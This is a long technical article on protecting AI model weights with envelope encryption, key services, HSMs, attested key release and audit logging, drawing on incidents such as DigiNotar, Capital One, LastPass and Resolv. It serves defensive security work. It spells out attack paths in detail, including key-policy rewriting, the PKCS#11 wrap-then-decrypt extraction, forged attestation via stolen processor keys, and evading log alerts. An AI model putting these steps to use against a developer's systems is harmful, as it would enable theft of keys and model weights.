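| Holder of stolen credentials | Little change | Little change, unless the proxy applies stricter rules | Little change |
| Insider | Cloud administrators lose some power, HSM administrators gain it | A second team can refuse requests | Staff may gain physical access to the HSM |
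| Cloud operator | Can't take data keys from a KMS host, but can read them on a rented server | Can't unwrap keys without the developer's HSM, but handles each key it helps unwrap | Same as single-tenant, unless the servers are on the premises too |
| Intruder on a loading server | No change | No change | No change |

The main reason to pay for a dedicated HSM is to protect against the cloud operator, and this protection helps most with checkpoints that no cloud server is using. If an unreleased model sits in storage for six months, the operator can copy its ciphertext but can't find plaintext in any server's memory. If the root key is external or on-premises, the operator can't unwrap the data keys either. Such a checkpoint also needs few unwraps, so an HSM's low throughput and occasional outages do little harm.

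A model that runs on 1,250 rented servers, by contrast, needs fast, reliable unwrapping, and the operator can reach the plaintext on any of those servers. In the running example, a shared KMS with a strict key policy is better for the production copy, and a dedicated HSM is better for the archive. The archive then needs its own data keys and ciphertext, because otherwise anyone who obtained the production keys could decrypt it.

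## Stolen credentials and misuse of the HSM's decryption service

A key service checks the caller's credential before unwrapping a data key, but it can't check the purpose of the request. If a thief uses a loading server's credential to send 200 unwrap requests, they look like the requests the server sends when it boots, and the service returns the same keys. A dedicated HSM, a higher FIPS level or a longer key doesn't prevent this.

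Limiting the number of requests protects data when each request decrypts very little of it. If a bank encrypted 100 million customer records, each under its own key, and allowed any one identity 10 unwraps a second, a thief would need 116 days to decrypt them all. At the same rate, unwrapping the running example's 200 shard keys takes 20 seconds, and a checkpoint with a single key takes one request. Each 32-byte reply is enough to decrypt 5 GB of weights, so any limit strict enough to stop the thief would also stop a server from loading the model.

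A thief who uses a stolen credential to unwrap the keys still needs the ciphertext, but can copy it weeks earlier or later. The credential has to work only for the few seconds it takes to unwrap the keys.

### Extracting the root key, using it or changing its policy

An attacker can abuse a root key in three ways, which leave different things behind after the developer revokes the stolen credential:

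| | Extract the root key | Use it through the interface | Change its policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the thief needs | A flaw in the HSM or its commands | A credential that may unwrap data keys | A credential that may edit the key policy |
| What the thief can open | Any data key whose wrapped form they copy, offline | The data keys which that credential may unwrap | Every data key under the root key |
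| What survives revocation | The root key | Data keys already unwrapped | Data keys already unwrapped, and the access of any identity the thief added |
| What the developer must replace | The root key and the data keys | The data keys | The policy and the data keys |

Replacing the data keys means re-encrypting the weights.

Policy changes deserve more attention than they usually get because they can turn a brief theft into lasting access. Graphlattice (2026) describes an attacker whose stolen credential allows them to edit a key policy. The attacker adds their own AWS account to the policy and sends unwrap requests from there. Even if the developer cancels the stolen credential the same day, the outside account keeps its access until someone reads the policy and removes it.

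### Conflicting key uses in PKCS #11

For years, a thief with an ordinary login could also extract keys from some devices by sending only valid commands. Clulow (2003), in *On the Security of PKCS#11*, showed how this follows from giving one key two uses. Suppose a device holds a secret key that may leave only in wrapped form, and a second key that may both wrap keys and decrypt data:

1. The attacker asks the device to wrap the secret key under the second key, and receives a ciphertext.
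2. The attacker sends this ciphertext back and asks the device to decrypt it with the second key, as if it were an ordinary message.
3. The device returns the secret key in plaintext.

The device's rules allow each step. The device can't tell that the message is a wrapped key, because wrapped keys and encrypted messages are both ciphertext. Forbidding both uses at the same time isn't enough if a program can switch "wrap" off and "decrypt" on between steps 1 and 2, so the device has to make the choice permanent.

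Bortolozzo, Centenaro and colleagues (2010), in *Attacking and Fixing PKCS#11 Security Tokens*, automated the search for such sequences. Their program, Tookan, probed a device to learn which commands it supported, built a model of it, searched the model for an attack and ran the attack on the real device. They tested 17 commercial security tokens, which are small devices such as smartcards and USB keys, and found 9 vulnerable. The other 8 were safe largely because they offered very limited functions.

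These attacks are mostly no longer a concern for developers who use a cloud key service, because AWS KMS gives customers no command that wraps a root key. On an HSM that programs call through PKCS #11, marking the root key "not extractable" blocks the first step of these attacks.

Envelope encryption, though, deliberately releases decrypted data keys from the device, which Clulow described as an attack. A PKCS #11 unwrap command normally leaves the unwrapped key inside the device and returns a handle, but a loading server needs the key itself, so the KMS decrypts it and sends it to the server.

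### Four incidents from 2011 to 2026

DigiNotar was a Dutch certificate authority, a company that vouches for the identity of websites by signing their certificates. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), a report for the Dutch government, reconstructs the 2011 break-in at the company. The intruder entered through public web servers on June 17 and had tunneled to the servers that issued certificates by July 1. The first successful forgery was on July 10, and the investigators identified 531 rogue certificates, a list they described as incomplete.

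DigiNotar kept its signing keys in a network HSM in a physically secured room. Staff had to activate a key with a smartcard before using it. DigiNotar had no records of when keys were activated, but some servers had been signing certificate revocation lists automatically, which requires an active key, so the intruder didn't need a smartcard. For one group of certificates, used in retail payments, the card had reportedly stayed in a vault throughout.

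Loading servers also need a key that works without anybody present, because they may restart at any hour. But the root key for an archived checkpoint can stay disabled until someone needs the archive.

DigiNotar noticed the intrusion on July 19 and revoked the rogue certificates it knew about. It missed one for Google, which somebody then used to intercept the traffic of roughly 300,000 users, almost all in Iran. Browser makers could stop trusting DigiNotar's signatures, but if an attacker copies a shard and its data key, nobody can stop that key from decrypting the copy.

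In March 2019, an intruder took personal data on about 106 million people from Capital One, a US bank. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2021) describes how she scanned a cloud provider's customers for web application firewalls that would run commands from outside. The commands returned credentials for the customers' own roles, and she used these to list storage folders and copy their contents to a server at her home. According to the indictment, she had more than 30 victims.

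Capital One (2019) said it encrypted its data as standard practice, but acknowledged that the unauthorized access "also enabled the decrypting of data", as it would with server-side encryption. Some fields, mainly Social Security and account numbers, had a second layer of protection with its own method and keys, and the attacker did not get through that layer. The extra keys helped because the stolen access didn't extend to them. Separate shard keys would not help in this way if the stolen access came from a loading role that can use them all.

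The password manager LastPass had a layout more like that of an encrypted checkpoint. The UK's data protection regulator set out the details in the ICO's *Penalty Notice LastPass UK Limited* (2025). LastPass kept database backups in Amazon S3, and opening them took three secrets:

- an AWS access key, to read the storage;
- the backup key, which LastPass stored in encrypted form in a source code repository;
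- a decryption key for the backup key, which four senior engineers kept in their own LastPass vaults.

In August 2022 an intruder used a developer's laptop to copy 14 repositories, including the encrypted backup key. LastPass replaced its AWS access keys between August 16 and 18 but kept the backup key, believing that the encryption still protected it. Meanwhile, somebody had broken into another engineer's home computer through a known flaw in media-streaming software and recorded the engineer's master password. On August 20 the intruder exported that engineer's vault, which contained the two secrets the intruder still lacked, and went on to copy backups until September 22.

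One LastPass engineer's account had access to both the ciphertext and the keys, even though LastPass had separated them in its design. The same password also opened the engineer's personal and work vaults. Customers' stored passwords stayed encrypted because only the customers held their master passwords. Model weights can't have an equivalent layer of encryption as long as the developer's own servers need to load them.

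In March 2026, attackers rewrote a key policy at Resolv, a company that issued a digital currency called USR. Resolv used a key in AWS KMS to authorize new coins. According to Rekt's *Resolv Labs*, which retells the company's own post-mortem, the attackers obtained a contractor's GitHub credential from a different project that had been compromised. They used it to add a malicious build script to Resolv's code, and the script sent them credentials for Resolv's cloud account. After several failed attempts to gain permission to sign with the key, they found a more privileged role that could manage policies and used it to give themselves that permission. They then created 80 million USR and took about $25 million.

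Live Bitcoin News' *Inside Resolv’s $25M Crypto Breach and the 80M USR Mint Attack* also reports Resolv's version. CertiK's *Resolv Protocol Incident Analysis* instead attributes the theft to an attacker who "gained access to a private key", which could mean the key left the HSM. Resolv's version is more plausible, because AWS designed KMS so that nobody can extract a key, and the new policy gave the attackers all the access they needed.

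### Which attacker each control stops

When administrators and users are separated, no single identity can both edit a key policy and unwrap data keys. An attacker who steals a loading server's credential then can't use it to give an outside account access to the key. The attackers' early attempts on Resolv's key failed for a similar reason, but they succeeded once they reached a role that could change policies.

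Short-lived credentials stop people who find an old one, for example in a log file, a backup or a published software package, but they do little against an intruder who is still on the server. A credential that expires after 15 minutes lasts 45 times as long as the 20 seconds in the earlier example. Securosis' *What We Know about the Capital One Data Breach* adds that an attacker with persistent access can fetch new credentials as the old ones expire.

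An attacker with a long-lived key can also create short-lived credentials. SC Media summarizes a case from a Google threat report in which a group used keys stolen in an August 2025 attack on Nx, an open-source development tool. Within 72 hours, the group had moved from the victim's GitHub account to full control of the victim's AWS environment. It generated temporary AWS tokens, read files in S3 and decrypted application keys. The developer in the running example should therefore make sure that nobody can use a permanent key to obtain the loading role.

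Grants let a developer give a service a few permissions on a key without editing the key policy. According to AWS, the long-lived grant that Bedrock holds for an imported model also lets it create further grants, which is how Bedrock issues its short-lived ones. A loading server only needs permission to unwrap. If it could also create grants, a thief with its credential could give another identity the same access. Grants don't appear in the key policy, so anyone cleaning up after a theft has to list them separately.

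A condition on encryption context limits which models a credential can decrypt. A thief who has the manifest can usually work out the context to submit, so the condition doesn't protect those models the way a password would.

mdpsec describes a software platform where such a condition was missing. Two functions of the platform's identity service passed encryption and decryption requests straight to the cloud provider's KMS, and the service forgot to check who was calling them. One key protected all customers, with no context to tell them apart, so anyone with a normal account could decrypt another customer's passwords and signing keys. Nobody had to steal a credential, because the KMS saw only the platform's own identity. A loader that unwraps keys on behalf of 1,250 servers could fail in the same way. It should set the context itself, based on which server is asking, and never accept one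 from the request.

A network condition makes the KMS refuse requests from outside the developer's private network, even if they carry a valid credential. The Capital One intruder hid her location with commercial VPNs and Tor, an anonymity network, and the condition would have blocked requests arriving that way. She might still have been able to relay them through the misconfigured firewall, so the condition makes theft harder but not impossible.

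A developer can also give permission to read the ciphertext and permission to unwrap the keys to different identities. In the running example, a distribution service could read the 200 shards from storage and deliver them, still encrypted, to the loading servers, so the loading role would need no access to storage. A thief would then need more than one role's credentials to decrypt the checkpoint, because the loading role gives access only to the 6,400 bytes of data keys and the distribution role only to the terabyte of ciphertext. An intruder on a loading server would still get both, because the server receives the ciphertext and unwraps the keys. The separation also fails if one administrator can use both roles, as at LastPass.

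### Two-person approval for access to weights

Anthropic has given one of the clearer public descriptions of two-person approval among AI developers. Under the ASL-3 safeguards described in its May 2025 report, an employee who needs access to model weights must log in with a physical security key, give a reason, and get authorization from a second person at the time of the request. Access expires automatically after a limited period. The company also requires extra reviews for some changes to the code of its security infrastructure, and expects outside partners that host its models to have their own approval controls.

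The main benefit Anthropic names for two-person approval is that taking over any one account is less likely to expose the weights. An intruder with one engineer's password and login cookie, like the one at LastPass, would need a second person to agree. Approval is weaker against the employees who use the system. Anthropic excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the scope of ASL-3, and defined them as people who have standing access to systems that process weights or can request temporary access. That includes everyone entitled to ask for approval. A second person still deters some of them, but busy colleagues tend to approve requests that sound routine.

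OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* lists multi-party approval for unreleased weights, along with encryption, multi-factor authentication and detailed logging. Maginative's *OpenAI Shares Insights on How It's Securing AI Research Infrastructure* covers an earlier account, in which granting access to the weights required such approval and an internal tool called AccessManager gave researchers temporary permissions.

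Neither company says in these accounts whether its key service enforces the approval. If an ordinary program instead collects the two approvals and then calls the KMS under its own role, anyone who steals that role's credentials can skip the approvals. It would be safer to give the program no standing permission and have each approval create a grant that expires.

Two-person approval also can't cover every unwrap, because a cluster restart can generate 250,000 requests at any hour. People can instead approve the deployment of a model to a set of servers, which then unwrap keys on their own. Approvals for staff can be rare because, as RAND points out, most uses of a model don't require free access to read its full weights.

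Resolv needed several signatures to pause its system, and the attackers kept going during the three hours or so it took to collect them. To avoid such a delay, one person should be able to suspend access, though adding it should require two. The drawback is that a single malicious administrator can then stop the model from loading.

### A sample key policy

Suppose the developer writes these rules for the root key of the finished model, demo-500b:

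1. The role "loader" may unwrap data keys, but only with the context "model = demo-500b" and only from the private network.
2. The role "publisher" may generate data keys with that context. It may not unwrap them.
3. The role "key-admin" may edit this policy and disable the key. It may not unwrap or generate data keys.
4. No role may create grants, or rewrap data keys under a different root key.

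The network condition blocks a thief who finds a loader credential in a log and tries it from outside. A thief who steals the publisher credential can create new data keys but can't decrypt existing shards, and the signed manifest prevents planted shards from loading. An intruder already on a loading server can use the service to decrypt shards, as expected.

A thief with the key-admin credential can get every data key unwrapped, even though the KMS denies unwrap requests from that role. Rule 3 allows the role to edit the policy, so the thief adds a fifth rule that lets an outside account unwrap every data key, and then uses that account. The ban on unwrapping adds one request to the attack. Resolv's attackers used the same method.

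To close it, the developer can take away key-admin's power to edit the policy, leaving it only the power to disable the key. A separate deployment system then makes any edits, and only if two people have signed them. That system becomes a target, and Resolv's attackers got in through an automated build process. The program that checks the signatures should therefore run where a changed build script can't reach it, and changes to that program should also need two signatures.

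An attacker can also obtain the keys without editing the policy. Rule 1 names a role, but the cloud provider's identity system determines which machines receive it. Someone with permission to start servers in the private network and assign them the role "loader" can run their own program there, submit the correct context and collect all 200 keys, because the request satisfies every condition in the policy.

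The developer can require two people to approve each assignment of the role, so that one stolen account is not enough to assign it. The key service still could not distinguish the official loading program from any other program on an approved server, unless the policy also includes an attestation condition.

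## Releasing keys only to machines that prove what they run

An attestation condition in the key policy makes the KMS check which software is requesting a key as well as whose credential it uses. The loading program must run in a trusted execution environment (TEE), the hardware-shielded area that confidential computing provides. A small TEE that runs a single program is often called an enclave.

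### How attested key release works

In the running example, a loading server would unwrap a shard's data key as follows:

1. The hardware computes a hash of the software it is about to start in the TEE. This hash is called a measurement.
2. The loading program generates a fresh key pair inside the TEE. The private half never leaves.
3. The hardware signs an attestation document that contains the measurement and the public key.
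4. The program sends the KMS this document, the wrapped data key and a request signed with the server's ordinary credential.
5. The KMS checks the credential, the hardware's signature and the document's age, and compares the measurement with the key policy.
6. The KMS unwraps the data key and encrypts it to the public key in the document, so only the program in the TEE can read the reply.

A thief who has only a stolen loader credential can no longer get the key. A request from the thief's laptop has no attestation document, so the KMS refuses it. If the thief copies a document from a real server's traffic, the KMS may accept it, but only that server's TEE can decrypt the reply. Replacing the public key in the copied document invalidates its signature. If the thief runs their own program in a TEE, the program's measurement doesn't match the policy.

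The thief could also run the developer's loading program in a TEE on a machine they control. The program would pass the measurement check and receive the data key, but it shouldn't reveal the key. Trail of Bits still recommends restricting which roles and machines may run the program, because someone who owns the machine can more easily deduce secrets from side effects such as timing.

### AWS KMS with Nitro Enclaves

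AWS Nitro Enclaves reassigns processor cores and memory from a virtual machine to an enclave. The rest of the virtual machine, called the host, carries all the enclave's network traffic, so an attacker who controls the host can read, delay or change any traffic that isn't encrypted.

In AWS's numbered measurements, PCR0 identifies the exact enclave image, PCR3 identifies the role assigned to the host when the enclave started, and PCR8 identifies the certificate that signed the image. A policy that requires a particular PCR0 value admits only one version of the loading program. A policy based on PCR8 admits new versions without being edited, but it also admits every old version signed with the same certificate, including any with known flaws.

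The KMS accepts a document for up to five minutes. In the running example, the checkpoint takes 320 seconds to download, so a server that unwraps each key just before its shard arrives would need a second document for about the last dozen shards.

In August 2026, Trail of Bits catalogued mistakes that undo this protection. One is in a sample policy whose first statement gives full access to the account's "root" and whose second lets the enclave's role unwrap keys if PCR0 matches. In AWS, "root" covers not just the account owner but any role in the account whose own permissions allow it to use the key, so an attacker with such a role could unwrap all 200 data keys without an enclave. Naming a specific administrator instead, or adding a rule that denies everyone else, fixes this.

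Another mistake is to let the host choose the root key. Suppose a training enclave requests a data key for a new checkpoint, and an attacker on the host substitutes a root key that has no attestation condition. The checkpoint appears properly encrypted, but the attacker can unwrap its data key from anywhere. The enclave image should therefore contain the root key's full identifier, and the program should check that every reply contains that identifier.

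The attestation document also isn't tied to a particular request, so the host can attach it to its own requests during the five minutes. The document has a nonce field that might have prevented this, but the KMS ignores it. The host can't read the replies, but it can pass them to the enclave to confuse it. It may also be able to alter them, because the KMS encrypts them with AES-CBC, a mode without authentication. The enclave can prevent both attacks by opening its own encrypted connection to the KMS and trusting only Amazon's certificate authority.

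The ReEncrypt command, which moves a data key to another root key, doesn't support attestation conditions, so an identity with permission to use it could bypass the enclave. Trail of Bits also advises against using AWS's C library for connecting enclaves to the KMS, after finding flaws in it that let the host attack the enclave.

AWS operates both the KMS and the system that signs the measurements. Trail of Bits thinks the KMS probably encrypts its replies on ordinary servers outside the HSM, where an AWS insider might intervene. Nitro Enclaves therefore protect better against an intruder on the host than against the cloud operator.

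### Azure Secure Key Release and Google Confidential Space

Azure Secure Key Release exports the stored key itself, encrypted to a public key from the TEE. Microsoft's attestation service checks the hardware's evidence and issues a signed token. The key service then checks the token against the key's release policy, which the developer can make permanent. Because the key leaves the HSM, it should be a key for one checkpoint, not a root key that protects several models.

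In Google Confidential Space, Google's attestation service issues a token that identifies the container image (a packaged program) and its environment. Google's permission system accepts the token as an identity and lets the program call Cloud KMS. Cloud KMS returns the data key over the program's encrypted connection without separately encrypting it to an attested public key, so the program must keep both the token and the connection inside the TEE.

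### Measuring a processor and eight accelerators

A Nitro enclave has no direct access to accelerators, so it can't run the example model on them. Since 2025, AWS has also let whole virtual machines attest, including some with accelerators, and AWS KMS accepts their documents. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a joint paper from an AI security company and the developer of Claude, compares several ways to bring accelerators inside the protected area:

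| Design | Where plaintext weights exist | What attestation must cover |
|---|---|---|
| The accelerator decrypts the weights itself | Accelerators only | Every accelerator |
| A TEE on the main processor decrypts the weights, then re-encrypts them for the accelerators | Processor's TEE and accelerators | The processor's software and every accelerator |
| The TEE or whole virtual machine controls accelerators that lack their own TEE | TEE, accelerators and the connection between them | All software in the TEE, and the settings that isolate the accelerators |

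With the re-encrypting design, each server in the running example has nine pieces of evidence to check, one from the processor and one from each of its eight accelerators. Each accelerator's evidence should cover its firmware and show that debugging features are off, since memory dumps and performance counters could reveal the weights. Skipping the check on one accelerator could send 125 GB of weights to an unverified device.

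The KMS needs to check only the processor's evidence if it relies on the measured loading program to verify the accelerators before sending them any weights. But if someone can forge the processor's evidence, there is no guarantee that the accelerators were checked.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic leave the connections between accelerators out of scope. The running example has to include them because its eight accelerators run one model together and constantly exchange data.

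### The Weight Custody Manifest

Attested release can also protect weights that a developer sends to a customer's own servers. In September 2026 OPAQUE, a confidential computing company, published a draft open standard for this called the Weight Custody Manifest. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, by OPAQUE's Imran Siddique, describes it. The manifest is a file that accompanies the weights, identifies them, and lists the approved software measurements and the required hardware evidence. Both the model's builder and the custodian who runs the key service sign it.

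The loading program requests a single-use challenge from the key service and returns evidence tied to that challenge and to a fresh public key. The challenge prevents the replay of old evidence, which AWS KMS allows for five minutes. The key service must already have a record of which manifest to trust, because a customer could write a more permissive one and sign it with their own keys.

Permission also expires, so the program must renew it on schedule or stop serving the model and erase its key. Enforcement depends on the approved program obeying this rule, and Siddique notes that changing a status value in Python doesn't prove the key has gone from memory.

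The public demonstration used synthetic evidence instead of real chips. It ran the key service and the loading program in one ordinary Python process, with a placeholder key (Pogorelec, 2026, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*). The 91 published tests check the protocol's logic but skip cryptographic verification of accelerator evidence. In Siddique's run, the key service released the placeholder key for the approved measurement and refused it for a changed one. This shows that the comparison works, but not that hardware protected a key.

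OPAQUE reports running the exchange separately on an NVIDIA H100 accelerator and on AMD and Intel servers. A developer would still have to test the exact machines it plans to use.

### Approved software and the people who approve it

A measurement identifies software but does not show that it is safe. An approved loading program may still have a function that exports weights, or bugs that an attacker on the host can exploit by sending malformed data to its network code. Inference software is large and changes often, so this is a serious objection. But attestation does narrow the problem, because the developer has to review one known image instead of trusting whatever runs on 1,250 servers.

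Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend removing unnecessary components from the image and having several parties build it independently. If the build process is reproducible, everyone gets the same hash, and a mismatch reveals code that someone added on one build machine. Comparing hashes doesn't reveal flaws in the shared source code, because every build includes them.

Anyone who can change the approved measurement can admit their own software. The two-person rule for policy edits described earlier therefore has to cover measurements and, if PCR8 is used, the key that signs images. In AWS KMS, a developer can also deny everyone permission to edit the policy, but Trail of Bits points out that a key's owner can still ask AWS support to restore a default policy. An attacker who convinced support staff that they were the owner might get around this restriction.

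The developer could instead run its own key service in a TEE, where an intruder in its cloud account couldn't edit the policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic read RAND's SL4 benchmark as effectively requiring this, because the key must originate in the TEE and stay there. Building such a service is hard, partly because some TEEs have no permanent storage, so it would have to run continuously and keep its keys in encrypted memory.

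Updates create routine work under a PCR0 policy because changing even one line of the loading program changes the measurement and requires a new approval. During a gradual update of 1,250 servers, the policy must accept both versions, and operators must remove the old one afterward. Otherwise an attacker could start a retired version with a known flaw, break into it and obtain the keys. A generic loading program with no model-specific secrets reduces the work because the same approved image can load many models. Urgent security fixes still have to wait for approval, so it's worth rehearsing that process in advance.

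### Physical attacks on attestation keys

Attested release also assumes that attackers can't sign attestation documents themselves. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, that extracted the key needed to do so from Intel server processors. The attack used a device costing under $1,000, while earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system.

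The researchers placed a small circuit board between a memory module and its slot to record the encrypted data passing through. Intel's memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. For each signature, the processor picks a one-time secret number and looks up a sequence of table entries that depends on that number. The researchers recorded the ciphertext of each table entry, then matched the later lookups against those recordings to recover the number a few bits at a time. Anyone who knows the number can calculate the private key from the finished signature, so the researchers needed only one signature to get the key.

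Because the processor was fully updated, documents signed with the stolen key looked completely trustworthy. The researchers also used forged Intel evidence to pass NVIDIA's accelerator attestation, presenting a report from a different computer while running the workload without protection. On AMD processors, they extracted a signing key from software inside a protected virtual machine but did not extract AMD's attestation key. They did not test Nitro Enclaves.

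An attacker with a stolen attestation key can forge a document that contains the approved measurement and the attacker's own public key. The KMS accepts the signature and measurement, then encrypts the data key to that public key. Two hundred such requests yield all the keys for the checkpoint. The attacker still needs a credential that the policy accepts, network access and the ciphertext, but these would be needed without attestation too. AWS KMS would reject a document forged with an Intel key, because its Nitro condition requires AWS's signature.

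Intel considers such physical attacks out of scope (*TEE.fail*, 2025), and AMD plans no mitigations for the same reason (*Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition*, 2025). The security writer Schneier counters in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) that enclaves are supposed to protect against physical access. For weights, his objection carries more force. SL4 calls for TEEs protected against physical attacks, and guarding the developer's own data center isn't enough because an attacker can extract a key from a server they bought.

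### Later attacks and lists of approved chips

Attacks in 2026 went further, and some need no physical access:

- De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026), in *DDRop*, built a device that makes writes to memory disappear, so the processor reads old data as if it were current. They used it to forge attestation on Intel's TDX, which protects whole virtual machines.
- Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted the secret from which AMD's EPYC Milan processors derive their attestation keys, using only software. They needed full control of the host and the ability to replace its firmware. One of their methods tries to change each of the secret's 256 bits permanently from 0 to 1 and reboots after each attempt. If the derived key changes, the bit was 0. With the secret, an attacker can forge reports for any firmware version, so requiring the latest version doesn't help.
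- *Mior* (2026) describes a software attack on AMD's SEV-SNP, the technology behind its protected virtual machines. It redirects the security processor's memory traffic to a device that the attacker controls, which leaves critical protections uninitialized. A malicious hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, can then read protected memory or forge reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) also covers Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in these machines.

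A cloud operator already controls the hypervisor and firmware, so the software attacks matter most to developers who adopted TEEs to protect against that operator.

Ordinary attestation identifies the software and the type of hardware, but not who has physical control of the machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes a related problem. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden tested seven ways to tie attestation to an encrypted connection, and with all seven an attacker could divert the connection to a compromised machine.

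One remedy is to accept only known chips. In *TEE Anchor*, Sakurai (2026) proposes that an organization sign a certificate for the unique identifier of each processor it manages. The key service would check this certificate along with the usual evidence. A key stolen from another machine would then fail, because the manufacturer's certificate ties that key to a different chip. In Sakurai's tests, the check added about 5 milliseconds and registering a processor took about 7 milliseconds, so registering 1,250 processors would take less than 10 seconds of computing. Intel has a similar scheme for its own processors, and AMD offers one to cloud providers.

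In a rented data center, the cloud provider would normally have to certify the chips, since only the provider knows where they are. Sakurai's design assumes that attackers can't physically reach the certified machines. It therefore stops an outsider with a server at home, but not a corrupt provider employee who can open one of the 1,250 servers.

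## Logging and detecting key use

A thief with a stolen credential or a forged attestation document can get the same data keys as a genuine server, but the key service normally logs the request. Whether the log entry helps depends on what it contains, how soon somebody sees it, and whether the thief can delete it.

### One unwrap event

AWS records calls to its key service in CloudTrail, its log of account activity. An unwrap appears there under the name of the command, Decrypt. For a server loading shard 17 of the running example, the main fields would look like this:

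```
eventTime          2026-12-01T04:12:09Z
eventName          Decrypt
userIdentity       role "loader", session of server 0417
sourceIPAddress    10.0.3.17
keyId              root key for demo-500b
encryptionContext  model = demo-500b, checkpoint = 120000, shard = 017
responseElements   null
```

The key in this entry is the root key. AWS's *Decrypt* explains that the log omits the ciphertext in the request and the plaintext in the reply, which here are the wrapped and unwrapped data key. This keeps data keys out of the log, but the encryption context is then the only sign of which one the caller unwrapped. If the developer leaves the checkpoint number out of the context, an investigator can't tell a request for today's model from one for last year's.

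The entry also doesn't show how long the server kept the data key, which bytes it decrypted, or where the plaintext went. The entry is the same whether the server erases the key after 1.6 seconds or sends it to a thief.

Caching and intermediate keys further reduce what the log records. With one checkpoint key per server, a full restart leaves 1,250 entries instead of 250,000, and each entry covers the whole model. If one loader distributes the keys, every entry has the loader's identity, so the loader needs its own log of which server received which key. Reloading with a cached key leaves no entry.

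### What storage and network logs add

Anyone who wants the weights also needs the shards, so storage logs fill part of the gap. But CloudTrail classifies reads of stored files as data events, and AWS's *Logging management events* (2025) states that CloudTrail doesn't record these by default. Under the default settings, an outsider could copy all 200 shards without leaving a record in the developer's CloudTrail log.

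Once the developer turns on data events, the encryption context can link the two records. AWS's *Amazon EC2 example one* shows this for an encrypted disk, whose identifier appears in both the server log and the encryption context of the key request. For a checkpoint, the shard number in the context should match a read of the same shard by an expected identity. An identity that reads many shards but never unwraps a key may be collecting ciphertext to decrypt later, unless it is the distribution service described earlier.

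Network logs record how many bytes moved between which addresses. They can show that a loading server sent 250 GB to an unfamiliar address, but not what the data was.

### Defaults on the three clouds

| | AWS KMS | Azure Key Vault | Google Cloud KMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs unwraps by default? | Yes | No | No |
| Logs administrative changes by default? | Yes | Yes, for management of the vault | Yes, and nobody can turn this off |
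| Delay | About 5 minutes on average, not guaranteed | 10 minutes at most | No figure in Google's overview |
| Retention | 90 days, or longer in the customer's own storage | Until the customer deletes the log | 30 days by default for key use, 400 for administrative changes |

Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service audit logging* classes unwrapping a key as data access, and its *Cloud Audit Logs overview* says that data access logs are off by default for every service except BigQuery, Google's analytics database. On a project with default settings, a thief could therefore unwrap every key for a checkpoint without leaving a log entry. On Azure, the developer has to configure "diagnostic settings" for each vault, according to *Audit Key Vault Data Access*. Microsoft then writes the entries to a storage account that the customer provides and manages.

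AWS's default is better, but customers can easily weaken it. Commands such as Decrypt and GenerateDataKey make up more than 99 percent of KMS events, and AWS suggests that customers who want a smaller log record only "write" events. Decrypt counts as a read event, so this setting still logs changes to keys but omits every unwrap.

For the running example, the saving isn't worth it. If each server reloads the model every 6 hours on average, the cluster loads it 5,000 times a day. At 200 unwraps per load and about 1.4 KB per entry, that is 1.4 GB of logs a day before compression, or 7 MB a day with one checkpoint key per server. According to AWS's *How CloudTrail works*, the first copy of these events is free apart from storage.

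Ninety days is a short time to keep key logs for model weights, because a data key unwrapped today will still decrypt a stolen shard next year. The developer should keep the key log for as long as the checkpoint is worth stealing.

Even a complete log misses some failed attempts. According to AWS, if somebody tries to use the developer's key from another AWS account and the KMS denies access, the attempt appears only in the log of the caller's account. Google may hide a person's email address when a read request fails for lack of permission.

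### Google's reason codes and the HSM's own log

Google can attach the reason codes mentioned earlier to key requests, a feature it calls Key Access Justifications. Besides legal demands, the codes cover customer-initiated access, support work and Google's own system operations. Google's key service can also reject requests whose reason isn't on the customer's list. Google Cloud records changes to this list in the administrative log, which nobody can turn off.

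The codes don't expose a thief with a loader credential, because that request looks like access the customer started.

An HSM usually keeps its own log too, mainly of logins, changes to users, and the creation and deletion of keys. Customers of a shared service don't normally see it. With CloudHSM or an external key store, the developer has a second record to compare with CloudTrail. AWS includes the key store's identifier in each entry. For failed requests to an external store, it suggests looking up the request ID in the developer's proxy log, if there is one. An unwrap that appears in the external manager's log but not in CloudTrail deserves immediate investigation. Neither log shows offline unwraps with an extracted root key.

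### Finding one theft among 5,000 loads

Suppose each server unwraps one checkpoint key per load, and a normal day has about 5,000 loads. If the loads happen at random, the daily total has a standard deviation of about √5,000, or 71. A thief who uses a stolen role to unwrap a key adds only one unwrap, which wouldn't stand out in that total. The largest spike would come from a harmless restart, with 1,250 unwraps from known servers within a few seconds.

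An alarm on the number of requests therefore can't detect this theft. Thalassa Cloud's *KMS audit logging*, from a small cloud provider, recommends alerts on unusual decryption volume and on callers outside the expected accounts, and the second is much more useful here. AWS's automatic detector, CloudTrail Insights, wouldn't flag even the restart, because it checks call rates only for write events. It does check error rates for reads, which could catch a thief who guesses at permissions, as Resolv's attackers did.

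More specific rules compare each event with what the developer knows should be happening:

| Alert on | What it can reveal | How a thief can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| A caller or address not on the list | A stolen credential used from elsewhere | Send the request from a loading server |
| A checkpoint that no deployment uses | Theft of an old or unreleased model | Take the model in production |
| An unwrap without a scheduled load | One extra unwrap by a valid role | Wait for a real load and copy the key from memory |
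| A change to the key policy, or a new grant | Access for an outside account | Use an identity that already has access |
| Any unwrap of a decoy key | Someone exploring the storage | Know which checkpoints are real |

The third rule is the most powerful for the running example. The deployment system already records each server start, which should match exactly one unwrap from that server. The thief's request is the 5,001st and matches no recorded start. An intruder could crash the model on a server to cause a genuine reload, so the developer should also investigate repeated crashes.

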